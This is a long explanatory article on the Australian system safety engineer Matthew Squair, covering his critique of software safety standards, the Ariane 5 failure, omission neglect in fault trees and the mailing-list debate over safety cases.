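# Matthew Squair, system safety engineer and author of Critical Uncertainties

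## His profession, qualifications and teaching

Matthew Squair is an Australian chartered engineer who works in system safety, the engineering discipline of finding the hazards of a whole system, including its software, people and procedures, and removing or controlling them during the system's life. He has written papers for Australian workshops on safety-critical software, offered courses for people who manage defence purchases, and debated with European and American engineers on an international mailing list for the field. He also writes a blog, Critical Uncertainties. He is worth reading because he keeps asking what evidence entitles an engineer to call a system safe, and he tends to find the usual evidence weaker than many of his colleagues do.

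AI developers now face a similar question. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) drew on their work with critical systems to ask how the methods behind aircraft flight control might support AI safety frameworks.

### System safety at a level crossing

*System Safety Engineering*, a course description from the University of New South Wales, outlines the basic steps. Engineers first identify hazardous scenarios and their causes. They then eliminate the hazards or, where they can't, constrain the risk to a level that fits the system's purpose and society's expectations. They do this before the design is settled, because late changes take a lot of time and money.

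A reliable system can still be dangerous, because accidents can happen when nothing has broken. At a level crossing with flashing lights and boom barriers, the accident to prevent is a collision. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to an accident, such as a vehicle standing on the rails when a train is already too close to stop. A queue of traffic beyond the crossing can trap a driver between the booms even when all the equipment works as designed. *What is System Safety?*, an introduction to the subject, makes the same point by contrasting a chemical reactor that overheats and explodes, which is abnormal operation, with a car that collides with another vehicle while travelling at an ordinary speed, which is normal operation.

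The next step is to rate the risk, which combines how bad the accident would be with how likely it is. The American defence standard MIL-STD-882E has four grades of severity, and a collision that kills people falls in the worst, "catastrophic". Suppose records from similar crossings suggest one such collision every thirty years. One is then likely at some point in a working life of fifty years, which the standard grades as "occasional". A catastrophic severity and an occasional likelihood give a "high" risk, the top rating in the standard's table.

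Then the engineer chooses a control. MIL-STD-882E ranks the options in order of preference: eliminate the hazard, alter the design to reduce the risk, add safety devices, add warnings, and lastly rely on signs, procedures and training. A bridge would eliminate this hazard. If there is no money for a bridge, an optical detector could watch the rails and hold the train's signal at red until the crossing is clear. If the detector misses one trapped vehicle in a hundred, the estimate falls from one collision in thirty years to one in three thousand. The likelihood becomes "remote" and the risk drops one step, to "serious". This estimate assumes that the detector's misses are unrelated to whatever traps the vehicles. If thick fog both confuses drivers and obscures the detector's view, the likelihood falls by less than a factor of a hundred.

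The detector also creates new ways for the crossing to fail. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) forbids aircraft designs in which a single failure, or a combination of independent failures, could be catastrophic, and it counts human errors at the controls as failures. It also requires safety-critical systems to be fail-safe. At the crossing, a fail-safe detector would turn the signal red if it lost power. Equipment of this kind belongs in the most demanding class. In *Safety-Critical Systems*, Thomas (2017) distinguished safety-related systems, such as the temperature controller in a domestic oven, where the risk is fairly small, from safety-critical ones, such as the interlocking between railway signals and points, where it is much higher.

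Whether "serious" is good enough is partly a legal matter. Australian railways have to be safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". Nikandros (2010) pointed out in a paper on rail signalling that a court applies this test after an accident, with hindsight and under the influence of public opinion. He warned that complying with the industry's signalling standards may not be enough to pass it. In the example, someone may have to justify to a court why there was no bridge.

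So the engineers keep a hazard log, which records each hazard, its rating, the control they chose and the evidence that the control exists and works. They can use it to build a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Squair (2014) complained in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a mailing-list thread named after a newspaper article, that almost anything can be called a safety case. He distinguished a report of what the engineers found and did from a claim that the system is safe for a stated reason. Only the claim is an argument, and he thought most people on the list would recognise a safety case as a formal, documented and structured argument that one party makes to another. For the crossing, the argument might be that the signal always stays red when a vehicle is on the rails or the detector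 has stopped working, and that trials in rain, fog and darkness support both claims.

Les Chambers, another engineer in the thread, had written a safety case that was closer to the report. It covered an environmental control system for an underground railway in Asia, a project of fifty people over three years. The document set out what the team had planned to do, what it did, and the evidence. Most of the detail stayed in the hazard log, which Chambers checked at the end for evidence of corrective action on every hazard. He found this useful because people lose track of a safety program when staff come and go for three years. But he conceded that beautiful paperwork about a review or test often has no bearing on the quality of the review or test. Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, answered that a final report of this sort needs no special name. Her criticism was of safety cases in regimes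 where the company decides for itself how to meet a safety goal.

### Qualifications and published record

Squair (2016) listed his qualifications in his email signature as BEng (Mech), MSysEng, MIEAust and CPEng, in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a later thread on the same list. He has a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering and a master's in systems engineering, the discipline of planning and integrating a complex product as a whole, from its first requirements to its retirement. MIEAust means he is a member of Engineers Australia, the national professional body. CPEng stands for Chartered Professional Engineer, a credential for which Engineers Australia assesses an engineer's competence in practice. Chartered status is evidence of general engineering competence, but little evidence of expertise in any specialism. The signature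 does not give the universities or the years.

Squair's papers reflect this specialism. "Issues in the Application of Software Safety Standards" (2005), which he presented at a workshop on safety-related programmable systems in Sydney, is a critique of the field's main standards. At the next workshop in the series, in Melbourne, he presented "Safety, Software Architecture and MIL-STD-1760". MIL-STD-1760 is an American military standard for the electrical connection between an aircraft and the weapons or other stores it carries. At twenty pages, this paper is the longest of the ten in the published proceedings, *Safety Critical Systems and Software 2006* (Australian Computer Society, 2007).

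That title doesn't establish that Squair had a career in weapons integration, since an engineer can write about a military interface while working for a defence contractor, a government department, a consultancy or a university. Neither the proceedings nor the listing for the 2005 paper gives his employer, and his signatures name no company or agency. His mailing-list debates don't establish a career in rail either, as the subject comes up mostly because other people had worked in it. His firmest link to the defence sector is his teaching.

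### The courses with edVirtus

Squair offered two online courses with the training firm edVirtus. Australian Defence Magazine's *System Safety Courses* described System Safety for Managers as a one-day course for project and engineering managers. It covered the principles of system safety and how to fit a specialist safety program into an acquisition (the purchase and development of a large piece of equipment). System Safety for Safety Specialists built on it over three days, with more detail on how specialists carry out the work. Australian Defence Magazine advertised the courses as new and scheduled for November, while another notice listed them for May. Neither notice gives a year.

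The fullest outline, again from Australian Defence Magazine, begins with planning the safety program. Participants learned to identify the stakeholders, the safety criteria, the interfaces between organisations and the points at which to engage the regulator. This planning matters because a defence buyer seldom builds what it buys, and the people who know the design best may work several contracts away. In the 2014 thread, Chambers described an extreme case from civil engineering, Taiwan's high-speed railway, where his firm was five companies down the chain from the rail authority. In such a chain, firms can easily leave a hazard that arises where their equipment meets with no one responsible for it, unless someone has assigned it at the start.

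The course also presented the safety case as work to start at the beginning of a project. At the concept stage, the buyer can still decide the conditions and uses for which the equipment has to be safe, and can ask how crews will maintain it and eventually dispose of it. The buyer can also write the evidence it will need into the contract. A supplier who learns only at delivery that the buyer wants design analyses and test records may not have them, and may never have known which hazards of the finished aircraft or ship its component could contribute to.

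According to the same outline, a safety case provides a credible argument for the safety of the system, with evidence to support it. In the 2014 thread, however, Squair said he had gone back and forth on safety cases and had come down against them. The notices carry no year, so they don't show whether he was teaching the method before or after he reached that view. Either way, he need not have contradicted himself, because engineers who work under a regime that requires safety cases have to know how to produce one, whatever their teacher thinks of the regime.

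The remaining topics were the difficulties that complex hardware and software, human factors and off-the-shelf purchases each bring, with case studies. Software is difficult because it doesn't wear out and fail at a measurable rate, as a relay does. A faulty program does the wrong thing every time the triggering conditions arise, and only then. MIL-STD-882E therefore grades software by the severity of the possible accident and how much control the software has, without estimating how often it will fail. Software that lowers the crossing's booms by itself, where an error could kill, falls in the top class and needs analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. Software that only gives a signaller background information about the same crossing falls two classes lower and doesn't need the code analysis. DASA treats software safety as a subset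 of system safety and wants it included in the formal safety program, partly because design decisions create new safety requirements, such as separation between parts of a program.

Engineers may also be tempted to assume that off-the-shelf equipment is safe because it has run for years without trouble. Squair examined this reasoning in a mailing-list debate in June 2013. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (Holloway, 2013) quotes the debate at length and adds to it. Peter Bernard Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, had opened the debate with the rules for "proven in use" software in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic and programmable systems. Ladkin reported a general feeling that the statistical route was impractical because it needs so much data. The arithmetic supports this view. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours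 is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one failure per million hours, an engineer needs about three million hours without a failure, or some 340 years on a single machine.

Squair's objection was more basic. He imagined a program with a fatal fault that testing has missed, running in an environment that happens never to trigger it. The program could run for an hour or a thousand years without incident and still contain the fault when someone moved it to a new setting. He concluded that, as long as the setting stays the same, a thousand hours of running are no better evidence of safety than a single hour. As a general rule this is too strong, because conditions vary even within one environment. Each further hour is another chance for a fault to appear, so a long clean record is evidence against faults that common conditions would trigger. He is clearly right about the move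 to a new setting, which is what a buyer of off-the-shelf equipment is making. He also asked whether 300 hours in one environment should count the same as 100 hours in each of three, and what the proper unit of exposure for such faults would be. He didn't answer either question, and in a later message he accepted that there was some room for a "proven in use" argument.

Nick Tudor, a British consultant, read the aviation software standard DO-178C as a hint that anyone who wants to reuse older software in the more critical aircraft functions should reconsider. Holloway, of NASA, added that the standard offers no guidance on models that predict software reliability, because its drafters had no confidence in the results. The 1992 edition had at least told applicants what to do if they wanted to propose such a model, and Holloway thought the removal of that advice might mean the drafters had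 even less confidence than before. This supports Squair's argument only indirectly, since these models use development data, such as the rate at which testers find defects, and not hours in service.

Bertrand Ricque, a program manager at the French defence firm Sagem, described the kind of person he and his colleagues were writing the rules for. A plant technician with ten years' experience takes a three-to-five-day course on IEC 61508 and returns as the company's safety engineer. His boss won't pay to stock new equipment, so he has to find a way to show that the old equipment complies. He thinks a device that has never failed has no reason to fail next time. Squair replied that the standard had become "a distorting prism through which everyone views safety", and that it too often hid the practical things an engineer could do.

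## His 2005 critique of software safety standards

Squair had been criticising his profession's standards for years before the 2013 debate. His 2005 Sydney workshop paper, "Issues in the Application of Software Safety Standards", discusses eight standards, including IEC 61508, in fourteen pages. It appeared in the Australian Computer Society's *Safety Critical Systems and Software 2005* (2006).

In the abstract, Squair remarked that engineers usually treat these standards as essential but rarely ask how well they work. He argued that naive use of a standard leads engineers to rely too much on weak inductive arguments for safety. He also argued that the standards give too little emphasis to wrong requirements, a major cause of software accidents, and that because most of the standards define a process, they are a poor place to record what the field has learned.

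Much of the paper's detail probably survives in a mailing-list post. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) shared long notes under the exact title of Squair's paper. Loebl made them between 2008 and 2010, while studying whether decades of failure-free running qualified a company's software for American nuclear reactors. Loebl describes them as quotations and private notes, claims no authorship, and doesn't name Squair. But the notes discuss the same standards, refer to "this paper", and end with a bibliography with nothing later than 2005. One item is still listed as submitted to a conference in June of that year. Most of the text is therefore likely Squair's, though Loebl didn't mark which sentences were quotations.

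### What a process-based standard requires

Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from mistakes in the requirements, the design or the code, and a second computer running the same program will repeat them.

Software also lacks the constraints that physics puts on other designs. Squair (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, argued that engineers now have to replace the natural limits of physical layout and separate components with procedural controls, such as coding standards. He worried about circuits that designers write as code. Changing one gate on a drawing is fairly simple, but the same change in code can alter other parts of the circuit unexpectedly. Martin King of Rolls-Royce pointed out that hardware had always had design standards, such as those for the size and spacing of tracks.

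Ladkin (2012), in *Hot Issues in Software Safety Standardisation*, defines the two main kinds of requirement: goal-based requirements specify what people must achieve, and process-based requirements specify what they must do. DO-178B, the aviation software standard in use when Squair wrote, is largely process-based. Engineers first assign the software a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Aerospace Testing International gives flight controls as an example of level A, maintenance data recorders of level D and in-flight entertainment of level E. The developers then write requirements, turn them into a design and code, trace the code back to the requirements and test it against them.

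The level determines how thorough the tests must be. Suppose a program deploys an aircraft's spoilers when the aircraft is low and either the left or the right wheel carries weight. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make each decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes at least four test cases. The program can pass all these tests even if the requirement should have said that both wheels must carry weight.

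### Compliance as evidence of safety

A developer who has done all this can truthfully claim to have followed the standard, but Squair distrusted the inference that the software is therefore safe. This argument is inductive, meaning its premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. According to Loebl's notes, every safety argument is inductive, because it uses a small set of data to predict what will happen in circumstances no one has yet observed.

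The notes describe two common patterns. Under MIL-STD-882, engineers list the hazards and show that they have eliminated or controlled each one. They can test each claim, but they may have missed a hazard. Under IEC 61508, engineers assign a safety function an integrity level and carry out the activities prescribed for that level. It is hard to show what each activity contributes to safety and whether the whole set is enough. Even an audit showing that the developer followed the standard can't establish that the standard is right.

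IEC 61508's highest level, SIL 4, shows why its drafters relied on prescribed activities. For a function in continuous use, SIL 4 requires less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. By the same arithmetic as in the "proven in use" debate, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take some 34,000 years without a failure on one machine, which is impossible before a system goes into service.

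The target may also be wrong. The notes cite Vesely and Rasmussen, who studied nuclear risk and thought estimates of accident frequency might be credible only to within a factor of ten, or a hundred for very rare accidents. Each SIL spans a factor of ten, so an error of that size could put the software one or two levels too low. If the engineers discover this late in a project, the developers have to do more work on software they may already have written.

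Induction alone is no reason to reject a standard, since testing is also inductive. Squair objected to weak arguments and the trust that engineers place in them. Holloway (2015) gave this some support in *Explicate '78*, noting that the text of DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, doesn't directly explain how its objectives help to achieve its purpose. *Software Safety Arguments*, a proposal for basing safety arguments on evidence about the product, also cites evidence that process-based development may not always deliver the required assurance. But Holloway also noted that compliance with DO-178B had been the main route to approval for airliner software for about two decades. That long use is some evidence in the standard's favor, but it doesn't show which activities made the software safer, or whether careful companies would have done as well without the standard.

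### Ariane 5 and the wrong requirement

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket illustrates the criticism about requirements. Squair may have used this example himself, since it appears in Loebl's notes.

The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about forty seconds after launch on 4 June 1996. Its engineers had reused Ariane 4's inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and movement. One of its routines aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4, this routine was required to keep running for about forty seconds into the flight, so that the crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 didn't need the routine after lift-off, but the engineers left it in.

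The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number stayed well within that limit on Ariane 4's path, and the developers had left the conversion unprotected to save processing time. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number overflowed. As its specification required, the unit reported an error and shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had already shut down for the same reason. The flight computer then interpreted the diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

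The software behaved as specified. The requirements for the reference system didn't include Ariane 5's trajectory, so a tester who checked the code against them would have found nothing wrong. The backup didn't help because it guarded against broken parts, and no part had broken.

Loebl complains in notes that DO-178B and Def Stan 00-55, a British defence standard for safety-related software, each spend about one paragraph on "requirements compliance". This is fair to DO-178B only if the phrase means whether the software requirements satisfy those of the wider system. DO-178B has much more on how to write and review requirements.

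A defender of DO-178B could also answer that the safety analysis belongs elsewhere. AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?* describes DO-178B as more a correctness standard than a safety standard. Engineers analyse safety for the whole aircraft system, using the companion standards ARP 4754A and ARP 4761, and pass the resulting requirements to the software developers. But Squair's list included ARP 4761 and the earlier ARP 4754, so he hadn't overlooked this division. Ariane 5, though not an aircraft, shows how the division can fail if the people who know the trajectory don't learn that the software depends on it.

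One remedy in the notes is to describe software hazards more precisely. In a real analysis quoted there, the hazard was an undetected software fault leading to loss of flight control, which is too vague to design a control for. The improved version specifies the module, the fault and the result. The fault is a priority inversion, in which an urgent task has to wait for a less urgent one, and the result is a loss of control output while the aircraft is following the terrain. An engineer can look for that fault and prevent it.

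Squair still saw value in tracing software back to its specification. In an exchange with Sherwood (2018) in *Collected stopgap measures*, he said that a developer needs evidence to convince a regulator that the "chain of custody" from system specification to source code is unbroken. On Ariane 5, however, code with an unbroken chain back to the specification would still have contained the wrong assumption.

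### What a boiler code records

In his third criticism, Squair compared software standards with those of other engineering disciplines. Pressure vessels are a good example. Process Engineering's *Standards for British pressure vessels* (2000) traces British practice to the 1850s, when steam boilers were exploding in cotton mills. Leveson had compared software with this history in "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software", an essay that IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021) carried.

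The American boiler code, which is in the bibliography of Loebl's notes, has a formula for the minimum wall thickness of a cylindrical vessel:

t = PR / (SE − 0.6P)

Here P is the pressure inside, R the inner radius, S the stress the code allows for the metal, and E the efficiency of the welded joint. For a common type of weld, E is 1 if inspectors have X-rayed the whole seam and 0.7 if they haven't X-rayed any of it. With a pressure of 1 megapascal, a radius of 500 millimetres and an allowable stress of 138 megapascals, the wall must be about 3.6 millimetres thick with full inspection and 5.2 with none. Through E, designers benefit from what earlier engineers learned about bad welds, even if they have never seen a boiler explode.

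Loebl's notes sketch what a similar standard for software could contain. It would begin with safety goals and architectural patterns, and go down to details such as how to fill unused memory and when to use a watchdog, a hardware timer that steps in if the program stops responding. It would also set out the evidence needed at each layer. Loebl argues that software is not too varied for such a standard, because a heart-lung machine and a nuclear power plant both pose control problems, and Leveson had sorted applications into only seven classes.

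Squair's criticism is strongest against standards that require a developer to review a design without describing the designs that have failed. It is weaker against IEC 61508, which recommends many specific techniques and so preserves some experience. Software practice also changes faster than boiler-making, so a standard full of detailed designs could quickly become obsolete. The notes only partly address this problem, by putting lasting principles in the upper layers and details in the lower ones.

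### Goals in place of processes

At the same workshop, Hamilton (2005) described a different solution in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*. Issue 3 of Def Stan 00-56, which the UK Ministry of Defence had released that January, required suppliers to justify their systems in safety cases, with explicit arguments and compelling evidence, rather than follow prescribed processes. Hamilton expected this to give suppliers more flexibility, especially with off-the-shelf components, but warned that both suppliers and buyers would need new skills.

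Issue 3 addresses Squair's first criticism fairly directly, since it requires a supplier to explain why the evidence supports the claim. It helps with wrong requirements only if someone thinks to question them. It is a worse store of lessons than a process-based standard because it leaves even the choice of method to the supplier. Squair later came out against safety cases.

Loebl's notes also describe a commercial problem. Under a fixed-price contract, a buyer who has specified only goals will struggle to argue after signing that the supplier's safety program is too small. According to the notes, the problem was milder in the United States, where the buyer usually covered the supplier's costs on development programs, including those of any extra work.

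Australia had its own standard, Def(Aust) 5679, first published in August 1998. In *Revision of Australian Defence Standard Def (Aust) 5679*, Cant, Mahony and Atchison (2005) discussed the issues that arose as the standard was being revised. According to Loebl's notes, the standard is prescriptive and, at the highest levels, emphasises formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software meets its specification. A proof links code to its specification much more strongly than a record of activities does, but it doesn't protect against a wrong specification. Even if Ariane 5's alignment routine had been perfectly proved against its Ariane 4 requirements, the rocket would still have broken up.

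According to the notes, Def(Aust) 5679 is the only standard they cover that discusses a conflict with the law of negligence. Most of the standards let engineers weigh the cost of a control against the risk, but the duty of care, as the notes describe it, requires all due care whatever the probability of an accident. DASA still similarly warns designers that a standard may let them accept a risk at a specified level without meeting Defence's obligations under work health and safety law.

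### The standards since 2005

Britain partly reversed its change of approach. The Ministry of Defence had declared Def Stan 00-55 obsolete in April 2005, expecting 00-56 to provide guidance on software. According to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014), that guidance "proved elusive" despite several attempts, and the obsolete standard remained one of the most frequently downloaded. The ministry decided to bring it back and now intends the new 00-55, which covers programmable elements of all kinds, to complement 00-56. The episode supports Squair's third criticism more than it supports process-based standards in general, since people evidently wanted guidance they could consult on how to do the work.

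In Australia, Reinhardt's *Safety Assurance of Aviation Systems* (2013) examined past military aircraft projects and found evidence that weak approaches to software assurance had contributed to delays and left risks unresolved. His bibliography doesn't include Squair's paper, although he deals with several of the same problems, including fixed-price contracts. He kept the idea of assurance levels but applied them to a system's architecture, the claims about its behaviour and the evidence for those claims. He also proposed a way to write these into contracts, a subject that *Contracting for Assurance of Military Aviation Software Systems* (Reinhardt and McDermid, 2012) had explored with a fictional example. He couldn't try the full framework on an actual project, so its benefits remained largely unproven.

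The main civil standards changed less. DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011, kept similar core processes and added four supplements, one of them on formal methods. The 61508 Association (2023) still used the 2010 edition of IEC 61508's software part in its guidance for assessors. In *Can software engineering methods give us better software safety standards?*, Inge (2023) suggested treating a standard as a kind of software that an organisation runs.

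Nuclear regulators have come closer to the record of experience that Squair wanted. Eleven organisations from nine countries produced the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Common position of international nuclear regulators and authorised technical support organisations* (2026). They have revised it several times since 2000, and it deals with practical problems from earlier licensing work. But it is written mainly for software reviewers, and a designer would still need other sources for the kind of detail that a boiler code supplies.

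## The blog Critical Uncertainties and his argument against safety cases

By February 2014 Squair was including the address of his blog, Critical Uncertainties, in his mailing-list signatures, and he still was in March 2015. The signatures include no founding date or description of the blog. When he argued against safety cases, he relied on omission neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to possibilities that a list or diagram leaves out. He gave a WordPress short link to a further discussion of the effect, so the blog probably covered it.

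### The message of 3 February 2014

The thread began when Ladkin recommended an opinion piece by the chair of the US Chemical Safety Board, who wrote that Europe had about a third as many chemical accidents as the United States. List members then argued over whether safety cases were part of the reason. Squair joined on 3 February 2014 with an objection from psychology. He cited experiments in which people overlooked what was missing from a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. He saw no reason to exempt safety cases in general from this problem, or Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which sets out a safety argument as a diagram of linked claims, strategies and evidence.

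He then asked why engineers call the document a "safety case" when an inquiry had suggested "risk case". He evidently meant Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. Squair thought the old name had lasted because the document's role is advocacy. He traced that role to the inquiry into Piper Alpha, the North Sea oil platform that exploded in 1988, and to a proposal that companies develop safety cases much as they develop business cases, whose writers usually want the project to go ahead.

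Squair therefore thinks a safety case shows at most that "the system is safe" is a reasonable hypothesis, which someone should challenge with independent methods and evidence before anyone accepts it. He would have more faith in safety cases if they always had to undergo "pitiless non-advocate reviews", and more still if their authors had to argue that the system was unsafe.

The history matters little here, because a document can start as advocacy and become something else, and renaming it wouldn't change which company writes it. It matters more that a supplier who needs approval chooses both the claims and the evidence. The psychological objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because even an honest author can leave something out and an honest reader can miss the omission.

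### The car that wouldn't start

In the main experiment, which dates from 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein varied the structure of a fault tree for a car that fails to start (*Fault Trees*, reprinted 2012). *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the procedure and gives the figures.

Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays came from each branch of the tree. The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh branch covered all other problems. Some participants saw a pruned tree, with three of the named branches missing. The instructions told everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

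The 93 students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5 delays in 100 to the starting system, 14.4 to the ignition and 5.1 to mischief, and put 7.8 under "other". Students who saw a tree without those three branches should have put all four amounts, a total of 46.8, under "other", but they put 14.0 there. They attributed most of the difference to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26.4 to 43.2 and the fuel system's from 19.3 to 30.9.

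| Group with a pruned tree | Missing branches | Expected "other" | Actual "other" | Share of missing delays moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8 | 14.0 | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine | 61.1 | 22.7 | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1 | 21.5 | 41% |

The mechanics averaged about fifteen years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues called them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems harsh, because the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing delays to "other", while students with the same pruned tree moved about a sixth. But the groups were small, and the expected figure for the mechanics came from only thirteen who saw the full tree. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same bias, also found that people who knew more about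 the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust enough. An experienced safety reviewer should therefore do better than a student, but may still miss a lot.

The task in a second study by Slovic and colleagues was closer to a safety reviewer's. People who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. A reviewer who makes the same mistake will underestimate the total risk as well as misjudge where it comes from.

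The experiments compared one group's estimates with another's, so none of these figures shows what actually stops cars from starting. The full tree may have led people to exaggerate the causes it named. The 1978 paper provides some support for this, as Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two. So a supplier could make a hazard look smaller by merging it with others, without making any false statement.

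Psychologists have also disagreed about why people neglect the missing branches. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations. One is availability, where the missing causes don't come to mind. Another is ambiguity, where people aren't sure where a cause belongs and put it under a branch they can see. The third is credibility, where they trust whoever drew the tree to have included what matters. Which explanation is right affects how much Squair's remedy would help. Hostility should help with credibility, because a hostile reviewer is unlikely to trust whoever drew the tree. It should help less with availability, because suspicion alone won't make a reviewer think of a hazard that has never occurred to them. For that, the reviewer needs different knowledge or a different method of looking for hazards.

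Squair also cited follow-up work by Silvera in the 2000s but gave no title. David Silvera co-wrote *Debiasing omission neglect* (Kardes, Posavac and colleagues, 2006), a business-research paper on countering the bias. The literature was still small when Squair wrote. *Omission of Negligence*, a Portuguese-language review, found only nineteen articles from 1988 to 2014 and called for more research.

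### From fault trees to safety arguments

Squair cited no experiment on GSN, so he is reasoning by analogy from fault trees to safety cases. The analogy holds well for a safety case organized hazard by hazard. At the level crossing with the optical detector, a GSN diagram might start from the claim that the crossing is acceptably safe. The supporting claims would be that the booms work, that the detector picks up trapped vehicles, and that the signal turns red if the detector loses power, each with its test results. A reviewer could check every box in this diagram and find no fault with any of them, even though the diagram leaves out fog.

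Reviewers might, however, be more alert to omissions than the students were. The students had to divide up 100 delays, whereas a reviewer should ask whether the lower claims are enough to support the one above, which is close to asking what is missing. But the students neglected the omissions even though they had been warned that the tree was probably incomplete and it included a branch for everything else. GSN has no standard symbol for hazards that nobody thought of, so a reviewer may get less prompting than the students did.

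Engineers do leave out branches that matter. Slovic and colleagues gave the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because the designers hadn't kept the systems' electrical cables apart. They also cited the DC-10 airliner, whose designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. Bloomfield and Rushby write, more broadly, that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements validation, where engineers check that the requirements deal with all the hazards. Their example is the Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control software MCAS, where the engineers hadn't dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. This agrees with Squair's earlier complaint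 that software standards pay too little attention to wrong requirements.

Still, omission neglect isn't limited to diagrams or safety cases. A hazard log, a checklist in a standard, or the final report of a prescriptive safety program can also leave out a hazard, so any objection to safety cases on this ground applies to them too. The effect is a good reason to distrust a review that considers only the supplier's own document, but it gives little reason to prefer one type of document to another.

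Squair did not object to all drawings. In a 2015 exchange about circuits that designers write as code, he argued that a well-laid-out schematic is fairly easy to review and that translating it into code makes the reviewer's job harder, because the "semantic distance" between the code and the circuit is greater. Unlike a schematic, which shows the circuit that someone intends to build, a GSN diagram shows only the reasons its author chose to give. A clear layout makes those reasons easier to follow but doesn't reveal missing ones.

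### The other engineers in the thread

Before Squair joined the thread, Martyn Thomas had defended the British approach. Thomas was a non-executive director of the Health and Safety Laboratory, which carries out research for Britain's safety regulator. He thought Britain was unusual in combining goal-based regulation and safety cases with a regulator that has its own expert laboratory, and he reported growing interest from governments in the Far and Middle East. Squair wanted independent evidence, and a regulator that can blow up a test rig or crush a tanker doesn't have to rely on the supplier's. Few regulators have such a laboratory, so a country that copied only the safety cases might miss the most useful part of the British system.

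Leveson doubted that safety cases had much to do with Britain's safety record. She dated the country's exceptional performance to at least a century before them, and noted that Britain had been the first to act on steam-engine explosions. She also warned that accident rates vary between countries for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as the technology their farms use and the dangerous plants that richer countries place in poorer ones. Her counterexample was SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, which has an outstanding record and doesn't use safety cases. But one successful program is no better evidence than one successful country. She asked for scientific evaluations of the different regimes, but neither side produced one.

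Her other objection concerned motives. After she published a paper against safety cases, government employees, company lawyers and engineers started calling her. She came to believe that some American companies were promoting safety cases to escape strict procedural standards. They seemed to expect that they could write whatever they liked in a safety case and save the time and money they had to spend on hazard analysis. This objection is political and could be right even if reviewers could easily spot omissions.

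Tracy White, who worked under a safety regulator, found this puzzling. White used the safety case mainly to communicate with the regulator, and expected it to cover hazard identification and compliance with the codes that represent good practice. White thought anyone who believed it replaced regulation was ignorant of its purpose. This answers Leveson only where a regulator insists on such content, and the companies she had in mind hoped to work under a regulator that didn't.

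Chambers had a similar experience in rail. The European rail standards for his underground project prescribed the engineering process in detail and also required a safety case, so he never had to choose between the two. He found the safety case a clean way to communicate with the rail authority, which was "pleased and astounded" by the effort. He agreed entirely with Leveson about confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes, but he saw it in every kind of regulation. He also doubted that a regulator would ever find a problem hidden in the details, and thought regulators should concentrate on gross departures from good practice. His example was Fukushima, where people had written books about the risk of a tsunami flooding the backup generators before it happened.

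That example supports Squair's argument. Outsiders knew about the branch missing from the plant's defences, and an independent reviewer might have insisted on it. Chambers also described a use for safety cases that Squair's objections don't address. He argued that a company that produces no paperwork probably lacks a safety culture, and one that produces bad paperwork lacks the people it needs. On this view, a safety case helps a regulator decide which suppliers to investigate, even if it proves little about the system.

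### Defeaters and frontier AI

Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and their later method, Assurance 2.0, meets several of Squair's demands. They regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance, and they counter them with defeaters, which are claims that express doubt about some part of the argument. At the crossing, a defeater might be that fog can blind the detector. Before the engineers can finish the case, they must refute each defeater with evidence or openly accept it as a residual risk. The method also allows counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion, and arguments in which the engineers try to refute the claim that the system is unsafe. Squair had asked for something stronger, a case in which the engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

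Assurance 2.0 also has a more direct answer to omission neglect. It generally requires that the lower claims in an argument together guarantee the one above. To get from "we have controlled these four hazards" to "we have controlled the hazards", the engineers must also claim that there are only four, and a reviewer can challenge that specific claim. The car experiment suggests that this may not be enough, since an explicit warning about missing causes did little to help the students.

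The method treats evidence in the same sceptical way. One of its measures, from the statistician I. J. Good, compares how likely the evidence E is if a claim C is true with how likely it is if C is false:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

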